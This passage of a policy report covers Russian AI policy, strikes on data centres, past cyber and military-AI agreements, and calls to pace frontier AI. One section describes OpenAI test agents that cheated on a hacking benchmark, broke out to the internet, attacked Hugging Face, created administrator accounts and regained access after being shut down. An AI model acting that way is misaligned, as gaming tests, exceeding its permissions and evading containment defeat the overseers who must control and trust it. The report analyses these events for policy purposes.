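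Poorer countries could get models and training that they can't afford now, and Beijing would gain influence over the standards they adopt. Some governments are clearly interested. Akorda's *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's "remarkable achievements" at the next conference in Shanghai. In November he sat beside Putin at a conference in Moscow, so his attendance in Shanghai did not commit him exclusively to China.

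### Putin revises his prediction

In September 2017, Putin told students in Yaroslavl that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that it would be highly undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its knowledge, according to the Serbian newspaper Dnevnik.

On 26 November 2026 he revised the remark at AI Journey, an annual conference organised by the state-controlled bank Sberbank. According to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, he said the situation had changed "radically" and even the latest AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority. To lead, he said, a country also had to reorganise its factories, offices and public services so that people and autonomous systems worked well together. He proposed a new national strategy to achieve this by 2036.

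This argument is sensible because a country can have an excellent model and barely use it. It also suits Putin, since Russia has no frontier model. In 2017 he worried about a monopoly on AI, but he now says AI will become a public good that is "pointless and impossible to monopolize". Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports that he also doubted that the enormous investments in the most advanced models would pay off and warned of risks to the banks financing them. If he is right on both points, Russia has lost less by falling behind than his 2017 remark implied.

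He still wants Russia to have its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other software. Pravda.ru (2026), a Russian news site that isn't part of the Pravda network, quotes him as saying that Russia must avoid another situation in which "someone presses a button and everything stops working". His example was foreign suppliers that "simply left", causing difficulties for the businesses that relied on them. Many Western technology companies did leave after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some because of sanctions. He thought a supplier that stayed and secretly used its software for its own purposes would be no less dangerous.

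Putin also argued that a model trained on foreign values would quietly pass them on to millions of people. The Insider reports that he cited research on "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's preferences from data the other produced. In one experiment, a model acquired a preference for owls after training on number sequences from a model that already had it. But this research concerns transfer between models with similar designs and doesn't test their effect on users. It is also a better argument against building Russian models on Qwen than against Russians using a foreign chatbot.

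### Limits for agents, without a halt

Putin also said that Russia should define the steps AI agents cannot take without human control and participation, according to the Russian news site Life.ru (2026). He warned that agents were becoming smarter and "more cunning" and were trying to get around some bans. He also wanted liability insurance for their mistakes and a legal way for them to make and carry out deals.

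He did not list the forbidden steps, at least in the published accounts. A limit of this kind might let an agent draft a payment but require an employee to approve it. It would restrict running systems without restricting the training of new models. He still expected agents to replace mid-level specialists in some fields, Vedomosti (2026) reports. He saw this partly as an answer to Russia's shortage of workers.

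In the same speech, Putin cited AI-driven cyberattacks as a reason for policy. He said specialists were calling October 2026 a "black October" because of a surge in attacks using AI, and he wanted more Russian AI and effective protection for the state, its critical infrastructure, businesses and citizens. But he also said that excessive bans were a mistake and that blocking the technology was impossible. He did not mention Russia's own operations.

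### What Russian law counts as sovereign

The law that Putin signed in July covers large foundation models, which it defines as having at least one billion parameters. That is a low bar, because the Qwen model behind LAMEHUG has 32 times as many. The state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) explains that the law creates two privileged categories:

- A sovereign model comes from a Russian company that controls it at every stage. It must be technically reproducible and run in Russian data centres.
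- A national model also comes from a Russian company but may include foreign components published under an open licence.

Both kinds of model need confirmation that they comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". In return, their developers get state support and can train on data from government systems. The news agency Interfax (2026) reports that the government may require sensitive state systems to use only these models. China requires a similar values test before a developer can offer a chatbot to the public, whereas Russia's test is a condition of receiving a privileged status.

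According to the Russian outlet Ukraina.ru (2026), the government gave way after large companies objected to a much stricter draft of the law from March. The draft would have restricted training to officially approved data of Russian origin, which would have made a fully Russian language model impossible to build. Under the national category, a bank could build on Qwen and possibly still qualify for state support.

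The main part of the law took effect on 1 September, and its labelling provisions follow in March 2027. According to RB.ru, the digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, expects at least two sovereign models and more national ones, with the first candidates in the spring of 2027. No model therefore had the status Putin was promoting when he spoke in November.

### How independent is Russian AI?

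In Russia, Yandex makes the Alice AI models and Sberbank makes GigaChat. According to the regional news agency Tatar-inform (2026), Sberbank built GigaChat from scratch, but large Russian models run on American chips that reach the country through parallel import, without the manufacturer's permission. As RIA Novosti describes it, the legal definition of a sovereign model includes no requirement about chips, so a model could qualify while running entirely on Nvidia hardware.

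Russian officials' claims about the quality of the country's AI models are hard to believe. Maxim Oreshkin, a senior Kremlin official, called Russia a leader in AI alongside the United States and China and said its models lagged by perhaps six to 12 months, according to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*. China trails by about that much, with far more computing power and much stronger published results than Russia. The best Russian model ranked below old versions of ChatGPT even when Russian speakers voted. Oreshkin also said that Russian models understand local culture better, which is more plausible but wouldn't help them write software.

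The Russian state is spending little on AI relative to its ambitions. Ukraina.ru reports that the national data economy project for 2025 to 2030 has about one trillion roubles of federal money, of which 70 billion (about $875 million at 80 roubles to the dollar) is for AI. At $30,000 each, that would buy roughly 29,000 H100s, with a little over a third of the computing power in Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. Yandex and Sberbank also invest their own money. Putin acknowledged that other countries spend much more, but thought Russia's researchers gave it an advantage.

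The use of Chinese models in Russia keeps growing. On the platform of MWS Cloud, which belongs to the telephone company MTS, it reached about 400 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in the first half of 2026. That was 11 times as much as in all of 2025, according to the trade publication Sostav (2026). Qwen was the most popular model there, ahead of GLM and Kimi. Companies like the models' price and quality, and running them in a Russian data centre keeps customers' information in the country.

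Forbes Russia examined the digital plans of 55 Russian government agencies and found that 40 had not yet chosen an AI model, RB.ru reports. Among those that had, Qwen was the most popular foreign model. The transport inspectorate wanted to use Qwen to handle citizens' complaints but was also considering a small version of GigaChat. The culture ministry planned to search for museum objects by picture using a model from Meta, a company that Russia has banned as extremist. Some agencies said the foreign models were only for testing, or that no Russian product met their needs.

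If China stopped publishing new AI models, Russian companies could keep using the ones they already have, which makes their dependence less severe. Several companies told RB.ru that they saw no reason to panic, and an old model may be good enough for handling complaints. Russia is more vulnerable on chips, because replacements for broken ones must come from abroad.

### Drones over the data centres

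In October 2026 Ukraine struck data centres in Russia, causing a loss of computing that sovereign models could not have prevented. Russia had spent the previous month striking data centres and telecommunications sites in Ukraine. Zelensky said his country was responding "in mirror-like fashion", according to a Reuters report, *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* (2026), a Vietnamese account, lists five Russian sites.

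| Date in October | Site | User | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo | Yandex | Complete halt; two of the company's three AI supercomputers were there |
| 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Partial halt, with several modules out of action |
| 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Complete halt; more than 80 services disrupted |
| 14 | Balakovo | Sberbank | Strike on a data and AI centre; extent of damage unclear |
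| 18 | St Petersburg | The social network VKontakte | Extent of damage unclear |

The failures affected more than AI services. The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* describes problems with Yandex's voice assistant, its video calls and the interface through which other companies use YandexGPT. Banking apps and shops had problems too. Some commercial courts postponed hearings because they couldn't open their databases. Alexander Savitsky, who runs a dating app with 8,000 users, told Reuters that none of them could access it and that he couldn't reach his backup, which was also in Yandex's cloud.

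After the third strike, Yandex told cloud customers that its remaining capacity was unstable and advised them to use any other recovery plan they had, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026). But within days it had restored most of the important cloud services by moving them to other Russian data centres. Little evidence supported the viral claim that the strikes had silenced Russia's bots.

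Training new models may be harder to restore than ordinary services. A small website can move to any free server, but training a large model takes many powerful chips wired closely together, and Yandex had most of its AI supercomputers in one place. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), which relays an investigation by T-invariant, says all three machines stopped indefinitely. Soot from the fires caused short circuits because the data centres cooled their servers with outside air. Cleaning could take up to half a year, and replacing ruined Nvidia A100s could take years under sanctions.

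These estimates are uncertain because Yandex hasn't published a full account of the damage. Cybernews reported that it was unclear whether the supercomputers at Sasovo had been damaged at all. The setback would last years, as the headline claims, only if many chips are beyond repair and smugglers can't supply replacements. If cleaning works, the delay could be closer to months.

Even by the worst estimate, the strikes only delayed one company's development. They could not affect copies of trained models on other servers, including Russian companies' copies of Qwen. Causing a similar delay in the United States or China would require strikes on many more and much larger sites, and the country attacked would probably retaliate.

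Force was also a crude way to switch off AI. The governor of the Kaluga region reported that nine people were injured there. In Vladimir, the attack damaged electrical substations and interrupted heating and water. Ukraine could accept these consequences because it was already at war with Russia and wanted to retaliate for strikes on its own data centres. Its stated reasons did not include the danger of AI.

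The Kremlin still wanted more computing after the attacks. Six weeks later, Putin told the conference that shortages of electricity, grid capacity and components were holding AI back. He proposed partnerships between the state and private companies to build data centres quickly, and the news agency Regnum (2026) reports that he wanted the centres near existing power stations.

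## Earlier agreements on cyberattacks and AI weapons

The United States and Russia had already had a hotline for cyber incidents for 13 years when Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. China had promised in 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking, and in 2021 Joe Biden had told Putin which American systems Russian hackers should leave alone. These arrangements are the best available evidence of how the new channel may fare. Their success depended largely on whether a government could tell that the other side had broken its word, and what it was willing to do about it.

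### The 2013 hotline

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Putin announced three links between their governments, which the White House's *FACT SHEET* describes:

- The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malware that seemed to come from each other's territory.
- The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow had linked since 1987, would also carry questions about serious cyber incidents. Staff at the State Department and the Russian defence ministry run them around the clock.
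- A secure telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

The American and Russian governments wanted to keep a misunderstood incident from turning into a crisis. If American officials found Russian malware in a power station, they could ask Moscow about it before assuming that an attack had begun. But neither government promised to stop hacking or to answer such questions truthfully. Each side only had to staff the communication links, and the other would soon notice if it didn't.

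Michael Daniel and Nikolay Klimashin, the officials at either end of the telephone line, also chaired a working group on carrying out the measures, according to The American Presidency Project. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Washington suspended the commission that the group belonged to, but the link between the nuclear centres remained in place.

The United States used that link on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election. The White House confirmed that it had contacted Russia about hacking aimed at state election systems, according to a press report quoted by Election Law Blog. *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) explains that the message apparently went through an e-mail channel between the nuclear centres, although journalists wrote that Obama had used the "red phone". The message included a reminder, quoted by NBC Philadelphia,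 that international law, "including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace".

At least one adviser wanted Obama to tell Putin that the United States would treat interference with the vote as an act of war. emptywheel's *One Day After Senior Intelligence Official Leaks Details of “Red Phone” Call* (2016) discusses an intelligence official's complaint that Obama's actual message was muddled. Trump, who won the election, publicly doubted that Russia was responsible, so Putin had little reason to expect him to act on the warning.

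That December, Obama said he had also told Putin in person in September to stop, and that his government had seen no further tampering with the election process. The warnings may have worked, or Russia may never have planned to alter votes. The warnings didn't end the wider campaign. WikiLeaks kept publishing e-mails that the GRU had stolen from Democrats, and the Internet Research Agency was still organising rallies after the election.

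The United States punished Russia only after the interference, on 29 December 2016, when Obama expelled 35 Russian officials and imposed sanctions on the GRU and the FSB. He could have done this without the hotline, which let him deliver a threat quickly and privately but didn't make the threat more believable.

Most of what the two sides wrote to each other is still not public. In December 2019 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, proposed publishing the messages from October 2016 to January 2017 and said that Washington had refused. In 2018 the White House had abolished the post of coordinator, the official who was supposed to answer the telephone line in Washington.

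### The 2015 pledge on trade secrets

Obama and Xi Jinping made a more ambitious promise in September 2015. Each said his government would not steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its own companies an advantage. They didn't promise to stop spying on each other's governments or armed forces. The pledge also didn't cover preparations for sabotage, so Volt Typhoon's later break-ins at American power and water systems did not violate it.

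Chinese hacking of companies did fall. FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 on 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. By its count, the number of networks these groups were actively breaking into dropped from more than 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

The pledge probably does not explain the whole decline in hacking, which began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. Xi was also reorganising the army and punishing corruption, which probably made it riskier for officers to sell stolen secrets on the side. In the weeks before the 2015 summit, American officials made it known that they were preparing sanctions. The pressure that reduced the hacking may also have led to the pledge.

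The decline may also have been smaller than it appeared, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it or its partners discovered, and Chinese hackers were getting better at hiding. Much of this work was moving from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were generally more careful.

The pledge was only partly verifiable. A company could discover an intrusion, and its security contractor could sometimes trace it to China. To prove that China had broken the pledge, an investigator also had to show that the Chinese government was behind the theft and meant to help a business. A state-owned aircraft maker supplies both airlines and the air force, so China could describe the theft of a jet engine design as ordinary military espionage, which the pledge allowed.

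American officials nevertheless accused China of breaking its word. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking technology companies in association with the Ministry of State Security. Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, said the evidence suggested that China might not intend to keep its promises. China denied the accusation. Rosenstein was clearly giving past hacking as a reason for distrust, but he was talking about trade secrets, not AI.

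The two men remained out of reach in China, so the charges did Beijing little harm. The tariffs that Trump imposed in 2018 did much more, and his trade officials listed hacking as one of four unfair practices that justified them. But Trump had wanted tariffs on China for years and might well have imposed them anyway.

The 2015 pledge is a poor fit for the current dispute over distillation. Even if collecting an American model's answers amounts to stealing trade secrets, the pledge would apply only if the Chinese government took part in the collection or knowingly supported it.

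### Biden's list of 16 sectors

In May 2021 a ransomware attack by Russian-speaking criminals forced Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the American east coast, to shut down for several days. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files by encrypting them until the victim pays. Biden met Putin in Geneva that June and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure, from energy to water, that should be off limits to attack. Biden said afterwards that he had asked Putin how he would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields.

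Putin did not publicly accept the list, so it was an American demand. He agreed to talks between experts and said that most of the world's cyberattacks came from the United States. The list's 16 sectors, which include food, banking, health care and commercial buildings, cover much of the economy. The list did not make clear how Washington would treat an attack by criminals whom the Russian government tolerated but didn't direct.

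The first big test came 16 days after the summit, when REvil, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, attacked customers of the software company Kaseya, affecting up to 1,500 businesses. Biden telephoned Putin a week later and said the United States would expect him to act against such gangs once it identified them. In September another gang attacked New Cooperative, a grain business in Iowa, although food and agriculture were on the list. The same month the FBI's deputy director, Paul Abbate, said he saw no sign that Russia had cracked down.

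Russia eventually acted on 14 January 2022, when the FSB arrested 14 people whom it linked to REvil. The FSB said it had done so at the request of the United States. An American official said that one of those arrested had been responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline. The arrests were the best result of the Geneva talks and, unlike compliance with most promises about hacking, they were easy to verify.

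The arrests also came less than six weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, while the United States was threatening sanctions to prevent the invasion. Moscow may have wanted to show Washington what it would lose if relations broke down. Later in 2022, Russian officials said the Americans had closed the channel. A court in St Petersburg convicted several of the suspects, mainly of dealing in stolen payment card data and not of the attacks that had concerned Biden.

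Biden never announced a penalty specifically for attacks on the listed targets. According to press reports, American hackers working with a foreign partner helped force REvil's websites offline in October 2021, but there is no comparable sign that the Russian government suffered any consequences. If it had decided to leave the other gangs alone, American investigators could have seen the attacks continue but would have struggled to prove that anyone in Moscow had allowed them.

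### Russia's cybercrime convention

Russia refused to join the 2001 Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, partly because the convention lets investigators obtain some data stored in another country without that government's permission. In 2017 Russia circulated its own draft of a UN treaty on cybercrime. The United States opposed starting negotiations in 2019 but took part in them, and the General Assembly adopted a treaty without a vote in December 2024. Russia and China were among the countries that signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign there.

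Governments that join the treaty must outlaw offences such as breaking into computers. They must also help one another collect electronic evidence of these offences and of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if no one used a computer to commit it. Human rights groups object that some countries punish political speech or homosexuality that severely, so a government could use the treaty to request data on its critics. Technology companies and security researchers also fear that prosecutors will charge people who search in good faith for flaws in software.

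A government can refuse a request for several reasons, including a belief that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. This protects dissidents, but it also gives Russia a way to refuse to help with a case against a hacker it finds useful. The requesting government would know it had received no help, but the treaty sets no penalty for refusing. The treaty also deals only with crime and does not ban governments from spying on one another or running fake accounts.

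### Human control over nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi made the first agreement between their countries on military AI in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments announced that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This still allows many other uses of AI. For example, software could analyse satellite images for signs of a missile launch and calculate how long a president had to respond, as long as the president gave any order to use nuclear weapons.

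Experts worry about this kind of assistance. Klare (2025) explains in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that false or corrupted data could mislead the systems that inform commanders and lead to a hasty launch. The United States, Britain and France have promised more than Biden and Xi did. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, commits them to human control and involvement in every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use.

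Nobody outside a country's nuclear forces can check either promise. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but they cannot see whether an officer or a program makes a decision, because every nuclear power keeps the relevant software and procedures secret. A spy might discover a breach, but the spy's government might keep quiet to protect the source. The Lima statement also set no penalty for a breach. It probably held mainly because neither leader wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war.

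Russia has not joined the other nuclear powers in this commitment. When Mexico proposed a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command in October 2025, Australia's delegate noted that it supported existing commitments by China, France, Britain and the United States. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate called the resolution "premature" because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. He thought the nuclear powers should discuss these sensitive matters mainly among themselves and as part of wider talks on nuclear stability.

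The complaint about definitions is reasonable, since an officer with 30 seconds to approve a computer's recommendation would count as human control under a loose definition. But it doesn't explain why Russia couldn't at least make the promise that Xi and Biden made. Russia may want to keep the option of automating a nuclear launch. Its Soviet-era Perimeter system is supposed to allow a retaliatory launch if an attack has killed the leadership, though by most accounts people still make the final decision.

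### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly's resolutions aren't binding, but the votes are public and delegates often explain them. The Assembly's First Committee votes on disarmament texts in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually confirms the results in December. The 2025 counts below are from the full Assembly's votes, as published in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports China's abstention in the vote on nuclear command, and Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* gives the October 2026 result.

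| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Military uses of AI, December 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Neither opposed it nor abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Against | Abstained | Against |

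The main change between 2024 and 2025 was in the United States' position. Klare reports that in 2024, under Biden, the United States voted for a similar resolution on military AI. It also supported that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed the committee by 161 votes to 3, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, reports that 166 states supported it in the final Assembly vote. In 2025, under Trump, the United States joined Russia and North Korea in opposing the resolutions on both subjects.

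In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, Trump's delegation said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", because a global system of governance would violate national sovereignty and hold back innovation. The resolution only arranged informal talks in Geneva where governments could exchange views. The Americans said they feared where such talks would lead but welcomed discussions with other countries outside the UN. The talks with Beijing in 2026 were consistent with that preference.

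The resolution on nuclear command went further than the Lima statement by demanding human control and oversight over the whole system of command and communications. The United States, Britain and France said it paid too little attention to the benefits of AI. All the nuclear-armed states, which would have had to comply with it, voted against it or abstained.

Russia has been the most consistent opponent of a treaty on autonomous weapons. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), its delegate argued that these weapons could do their jobs much better than human operators and make fewer mistakes. He also said that existing law was sufficient and opposed "artificial prohibitions". Supporters of a treaty reply that a machine can make the same mistake thousands of times and that nobody may be legally responsible for it.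 Neither side has much public evidence from combat.

None of these explanations mentions hacking, botnets or election interference. China's came closest to connecting cyber operations with AI. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, delivered in October 2025, Shen (2025) discussed the two together and complained that cybersecurity had become "a new tool for certain country to suppress others", apparently a reference to American accusations and restrictions. He presented these as a grievance but did not say that any particular hacking operation had shaped China's position on AI.

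### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments vote on autonomous weapons in New York but negotiate about them in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2024 Russia's delegate called the convention the only suitable forum and warned against moving the discussion elsewhere. Russia said it valued the balance there between humanitarian concerns and defence, and it presumably also valued being able to block an agreement.

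In September 2026 the members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This was a real advance after more than ten years of discussion. They then had to decide whether to negotiate binding rules at a review conference that opened on 16 November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

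The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document, while the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted negotiations finished within a year. China said it would support a binding treaty when conditions were right. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French research institute Ifri, called this position deliberately ambiguous. It lets China sound more cooperative than the United States or Russia without accepting any limits.

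On 21 November, the members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that government experts will recommend whether it should be binding. The United States therefore avoided committing to a treaty, and supporters of a treaty got a much shorter schedule than the United States had proposed.

Russia's opposition weakened the result, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, and its procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. Excélsior reports that Russia was trying to stop the European Union from condemning the war in Ukraine at the conference. This separate dispute took up time in the only forum that Russia considered suitable.

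A binding treaty would still be hard to enforce. Two drones can look identical even if one waits for a pilot's order and the other picks its own targets, and a software update can turn the first into the second. Investigators might find evidence in the wreckage after an attack, but the army responsible could say that a person had chosen the target.

Some observers want governments to prepare for negotiations outside the UN in case consensus fails. Supporters of a ban on landmines negotiated this way in the 1990s, after the same convention had produced only limited rules. Their treaty was ready to sign in 1997, but the United States, China and Russia have never joined it.

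## Calls to halt frontier AI, and the three governments' answers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the American platform that had also hosted LAMEHUG's model. No person had directed the attack. People soon cited it as a reason to slow AI development, and OpenAI's efforts to contain the agents show how hard it can be for a company to stop a system even on its own computers.

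### Stopping OpenAI's agents

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up, and instead looked for ways to cheat. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how the test was marked, because they assumed, as their written reasoning shows, that the marking software would check how they had reached an answer. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

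Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. The three took no payment, but they had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could redact private information from their report. They did not examine the company's response, so what is known about its delays comes mainly from OpenAI.

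In its technical report, OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' message board, and they decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over an internal software store, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board |
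| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with this family of research models has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it |
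| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version from the same family |

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point, but nobody with the authority to do so saw the need. An internal team had noticed the message board in late May, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

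Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly described an attack by autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It found out only because OpenAI discovered Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored with a third company. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have spent a week wondering whether the US government had attacked them.

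Ending the agents' processes was also not enough. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys left behind by the earlier ones and used them to regain control of the software store. OpenAI's staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and rebuilt much of the affected network. Similarly, after police seize a botnet's command servers, the owners of infected devices still have to repair them.

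OpenAI owned the computers, controlled the model and needed no court order, advantages that the police rarely have, yet it was still finding versions to shut down nine days after identifying its agents. Nobody could shut down an open-weight model this way once strangers had downloaded it. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

The incident is a poor guide to how ordinary chatbots behave. OpenAI says its own later test showed that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. This is little reassurance about research models, which staff run without those protections.

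### A letter asking for brakes

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its role, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the short letter in full. The employees warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They want Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that would let governments and companies control the speed of automated AI research. They don't mention Hugging Face, botnets or any country's covert operations.

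According to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the employees wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

An obvious objection to the letter is that it requires very little of its signers, who can go on building more powerful models while Washington works on the tools. Companies seldom endorse demands that would burden them much, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed this letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording.

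The employees reply that a company that slows down alone will fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both prefer slowing down together to racing. But each gains by racing if the other slows and avoids falling behind if the other races, so both race unless they have an agreement that each can check.

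The same reasoning applies to countries, though less neatly. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that some of Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation and other borrowing from American labs. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy and might slow down too, though probably not by as much.

The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws soon backed the idea, writing in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They do not set federal policy, and the federal government handles negotiations with China.

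### Amodei's botnet

The best-known proposal came in September from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the Hugging Face incident showed that agents can attack targets nobody chose for them. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

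Amodei, who is prominent but holds no government office, connects botnets with slowing AI. He imagines a botnet that AI agents would build without orders. His argument does not involve Russia's botnets, which people built and ran for money or intelligence. He presents his figure of six to 12 months as a worry, and nobody can test it yet.

He proposes three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
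2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Under this plan, companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

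Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that suits the leader could leave its rivals behind. Amodei answers that governments should require outside evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that companies should act in the meantime because laws take time.

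The six-day visit to OpenAI showed the limits of voluntary access. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would need full records of what the agents did, interviews with staff, searches of the training data, and permission to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour. A company can withdraw all of this if access is voluntary.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including compulsory testing and audits and a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. But Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and because he believes it can be safe. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that AI can be safe without arguing for it, and that Anthropic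 encourages others to race by racing itself. Amodei replies that a leading company can pull its rivals toward safer practices. For example, when candidates say they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, other companies take an interest in it. This may well work for practices that cost little, but a company that slows down could lose its lead.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, want governments to go much further. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty to prevent "premature" superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people that is built before anyone knows how to control it. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" differently. MIRI's proposal comes closest of all these to ending a line of development, although governments could lift the ban once they agreed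 it was safe to continue.

The treaty would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4 in 2022. Training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need monitoring. Governments would also have to put any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors could watch. With a chip limit this low, the largest cluster allowed outside such a facility would take roughly five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. In practice an H100 might perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, so 16 of them would perform 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> and need about 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds.

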